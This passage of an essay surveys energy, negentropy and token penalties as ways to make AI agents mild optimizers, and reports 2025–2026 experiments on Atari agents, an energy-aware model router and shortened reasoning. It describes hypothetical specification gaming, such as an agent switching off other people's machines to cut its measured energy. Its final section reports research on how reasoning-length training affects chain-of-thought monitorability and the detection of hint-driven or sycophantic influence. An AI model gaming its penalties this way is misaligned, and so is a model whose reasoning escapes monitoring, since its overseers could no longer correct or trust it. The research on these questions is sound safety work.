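In another proposal, a commenter on the forum post *Laziness in AI* suggests separate penalties for the joules needed to reach a goal and for the computation needed to plan it, which could also be measured in joules. The commenter imagines an AI that values smiles. It could speak friendly words to everyone, or wire up people's facial muscles to make them smile permanently. The wiring takes far more energy, so a penalty might lead the AI to choose the friendly words.

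The example works only because the harmful plan happens to use more energy. Sending an order for one can of paint takes about as much energy as sending an order for a factory. LessWrong warns more generally that a mild optimizer might find a low-effort solution that still turns whole galaxies into pink cars. It therefore recommends combining mild optimization with a small, achievable goal and a separate penalty on side effects.

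A designer might try to cover such plans by counting all the energy use that an action causes, including the factory's. The agent could then raise its score by switching off other people's machines. To prevent this, the designer would have to subtract the energy that those machines would have used anyway, which no meter can measure.

*Laziness in AI* itself proposes a simpler scheme, in which half of the AI's remaining utility in each hour depends on not working too hard during that hour. An AI that complied would secure 50% of its utility by the end of the first hour, 75% by the second and 87.5% by the third. Another reader objects that a lazy AI could not do anything particularly complex or clever, and that a small chance of harm at each step would still add up over many steps.

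### Whether charging for negentropy would bound the agent

The reader who called a system that is penalized for using negentropy "genuinely bounded" gave no argument, but physics lets us test the claim. Suppose the task value is at most 1 and each bit of negentropy the agent uses up subtracts 2.9 × 10⁻²⁷, which matches a penalty of one millionth per joule at 300 kelvin. The agent then has no reason to use more than 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits, so its use of negentropy is bounded in the same sense that an ordinary energy penalty bounds its use of energy.

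Counting negentropy closes two gaps in an energy penalty. The agent no longer gains by moving to colder surroundings, because erasing a bit uses up one bit of negentropy at any temperature. It also cannot avoid the penalty by filling blank memory, as Maxwell's demon does, because blank memory is also negentropy.

Neither improvement limits the number of steps. The most the agent can compute with 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits depends on the hardware and on whether every step must create entropy, which is disputed.

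| Assumption | Most steps |
|---|---|
| Every step completed with odds of 20 to 1, as Norton requires | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Brownian computer with a push of 0.001 kT per step | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |
| Brownian computer with a push of 0.000001 kT per step | 2.4 × 10³² |
| Ideal reversible computer that may run infinitely slowly | No limit |

The reader's claim holds if Norton is right, at least for machines that complete their steps one at a time. But if Bennett is right, the agent can take a thousand times as many steps for the same penalty by running each step a thousand times more slowly, so the designer would also have to penalize the use of time and hardware to limit its deliberation.

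Another problem is that the designer and the agent could disagree about how much negentropy the agent had used. A memory full of the digits of π is almost as useful as a blank one, but only to a machine that recognizes the digits. The problem hardly matters for ordinary chips, because an energy meter is accurate enough to measure the free energy they use up.

### Experiments with computing, energy and token penalties

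In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained AI models with rewards that fell as the models used more computation or energy. These experiments show how trained systems respond to such a penalty, but they did not test mildness. The tasks were games with scores and questions with agreed answers, and no model could choose a high-scoring plan that its designers would have rejected, or move its computation to an unmetered machine.

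*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form of reward, subtracting a penalty for the energy used in computing from the task reward. Its example is a solar panel that turns to follow the Sun and cannot export the electricity its controller uses.

The experiments used 46 Atari video games. A standard learning program called DQN chose an action 12 times per second. A modified version could hold an action for up to eight times as long, and lost a fixed number of points for each choice. Both versions trained for 40 million decisions. The modified version learned to make 3.6 decisions per second on average, and scored higher than DQN on 75% of the games.

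The agent saved computation without settling for a lower score, by making fewer decisions when they made little difference, such as when the ball in Pong was moving away from its paddle. Early in training on Breakout, it halved its decision rate because it did not yet play well enough for its decisions to be worth the computation. As it improved, it made decisions more often again.

Orenstein and colleagues also varied the price from a tenth of its usual value to ten times as much. The agents made more decisions when the price was lower, as the stopping rule predicts. High prices reduced scores in Breakout and Asterix but made little difference in Pong.

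They counted decisions instead of watt-hours because the count does not depend on the hardware or software. For language models, the usual equivalent is the number of tokens generated, which tracks energy only loosely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that increasing the batch size from one request to 64 on a single H100 chip reduced the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) found that a fully loaded chip used about one-thirtieth as much energy per token as a lightly loaded one. A token penalty does not rise when a server is quiet, but it treats a token from a large model the same as one from a small model. In the H100 measurements, a model with 32 billion parameters used almost three times as much energy per token as one with 8 billion.

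### A reward based on measured joules

In *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a router, which reads a question and decides which of nine other models should answer it. The training reward included measured energy. Energy use differed greatly between the models. On one arithmetic question, the smallest model used 82 joules and answered correctly, a larger one used 638 and answered wrongly, and a reasoning model used 2,864 and answered correctly.

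All nine models first answered about 3,000 questions while the researchers recorded the chip's energy use above its idle level. In the main experiments, the router's reward was

- 2 − λz if the chosen model answered correctly
- −1 if it answered wrongly

Here z is the model's rank for energy use on that question, scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For models that used 85, 95, 280 and 3,800 joules, z would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Moving from 85 to 95 joules therefore reduces the reward for a correct answer as much as moving from 280 to 3,800. Wrong answers received the same reward however much energy they used, so when no model could answer a question, the router got no extra reward for choosing a low-energy one.

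| Method | Accuracy | Average energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Router trained only on examples | 50.2% | 823 J |
| Same router after training with the reward | 60.9% | 1,692 J |
| UniRoute, a rival router | 61.8% | 2,192 J |
| Router with λ at 0.3 throughout | 57.3% | 297 J |
| Always the same mid-sized model | 64.0% | 282 J |

The trained router used 23% less energy than UniRoute and was almost as accurate. But always using one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-7B, was more accurate and used a sixth of the router's energy. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this model answered only 26% of one set of difficult reasoning questions correctly, compared with 52% for the router.

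The results also show that the effect of a given λ is hard to predict. Training with the reward doubled the router's energy use, because the value of correct answers outweighed the energy penalty. With λ at 0.3 throughout, the router sent every question to the same model. The penalty covered the energy used in answering, but not the router's own deliberation about which model to choose.

### What token penalties do to accuracy and conduct

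Other experiments changed how long a single model reasons. A common method subtracts a fixed amount from the model's reward for each token it generates. According to *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), this method penalizes the steps needed to reach the answer as much as unnecessary elaboration.

A strong penalty can reduce accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained a model that generated about 2,100 tokens per decision and achieved 60.4% accuracy on pairs of test questions. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of its reasoning but reduced accuracy to 52.9%. *ExpThink* (2026) varied the reward for answers that were correct but too long. When these answers received no reward, the model learned to give very short answers and became less accurate. When they received half the full reward, it solved 82.2% of problems on a mathematics test with an average of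 1,417 tokens. Raising the reward to 0.7 improved accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on most tests but made responses more than 50% longer.

Shorter reasoning can sometimes improve accuracy. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models sometimes reach a correct answer, continue reasoning and end up with a wrong one. A penalty that stopped them before they changed the answer would save computation and prevent the mistake.

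Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, examined how such training affects a model's conduct. They trained three models on mathematics problems with three methods, which the slot machine helps to compare:

- ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed length, like a casino that limits how many tickets each player can buy.
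- L1 gives the model a target length and penalizes both longer and shorter responses, like telling the player exactly how many tickets to buy.
- The group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem and rewards the shorter ones, like charging players according to how many tickets others buy.

Only ThinkPrune sets a hard limit on response length. The group penalty depends only on relative length, so doubling the length of every response would leave the rewards unchanged.

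The researchers tested how much a model's written reasoning helps other models predict that model's answers to similar questions. In 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method, the reasoning became significantly less useful for this. In one combination, L1 shortened the reasoning by about 70% and roughly halved its usefulness. In another, the group penalty shortened it by 65% and made it slightly more useful.

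Most of the loss came from the models answering less consistently. Before training, one model's answers about diabetes depended mainly on a patient's glucose level, and it gave the same answer to the same question 99.4% of the time. After training with L1, it did so 83.5% of the time, although its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk factor for patients close to the diabetic range. A model that deliberates less can therefore become harder to predict, which is a disadvantage in an agent meant to be safe.

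The training harmed oversight less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the models hints about what a user wanted to hear, or misleading remarks about what most doctors believe, and checked whether another model could detect the influence by reading the reasoning. It usually still could after training, except when the reasoning had become much shorter. The drop in detection depended on how much the training had shortened a model's reasoning, not on its final length.
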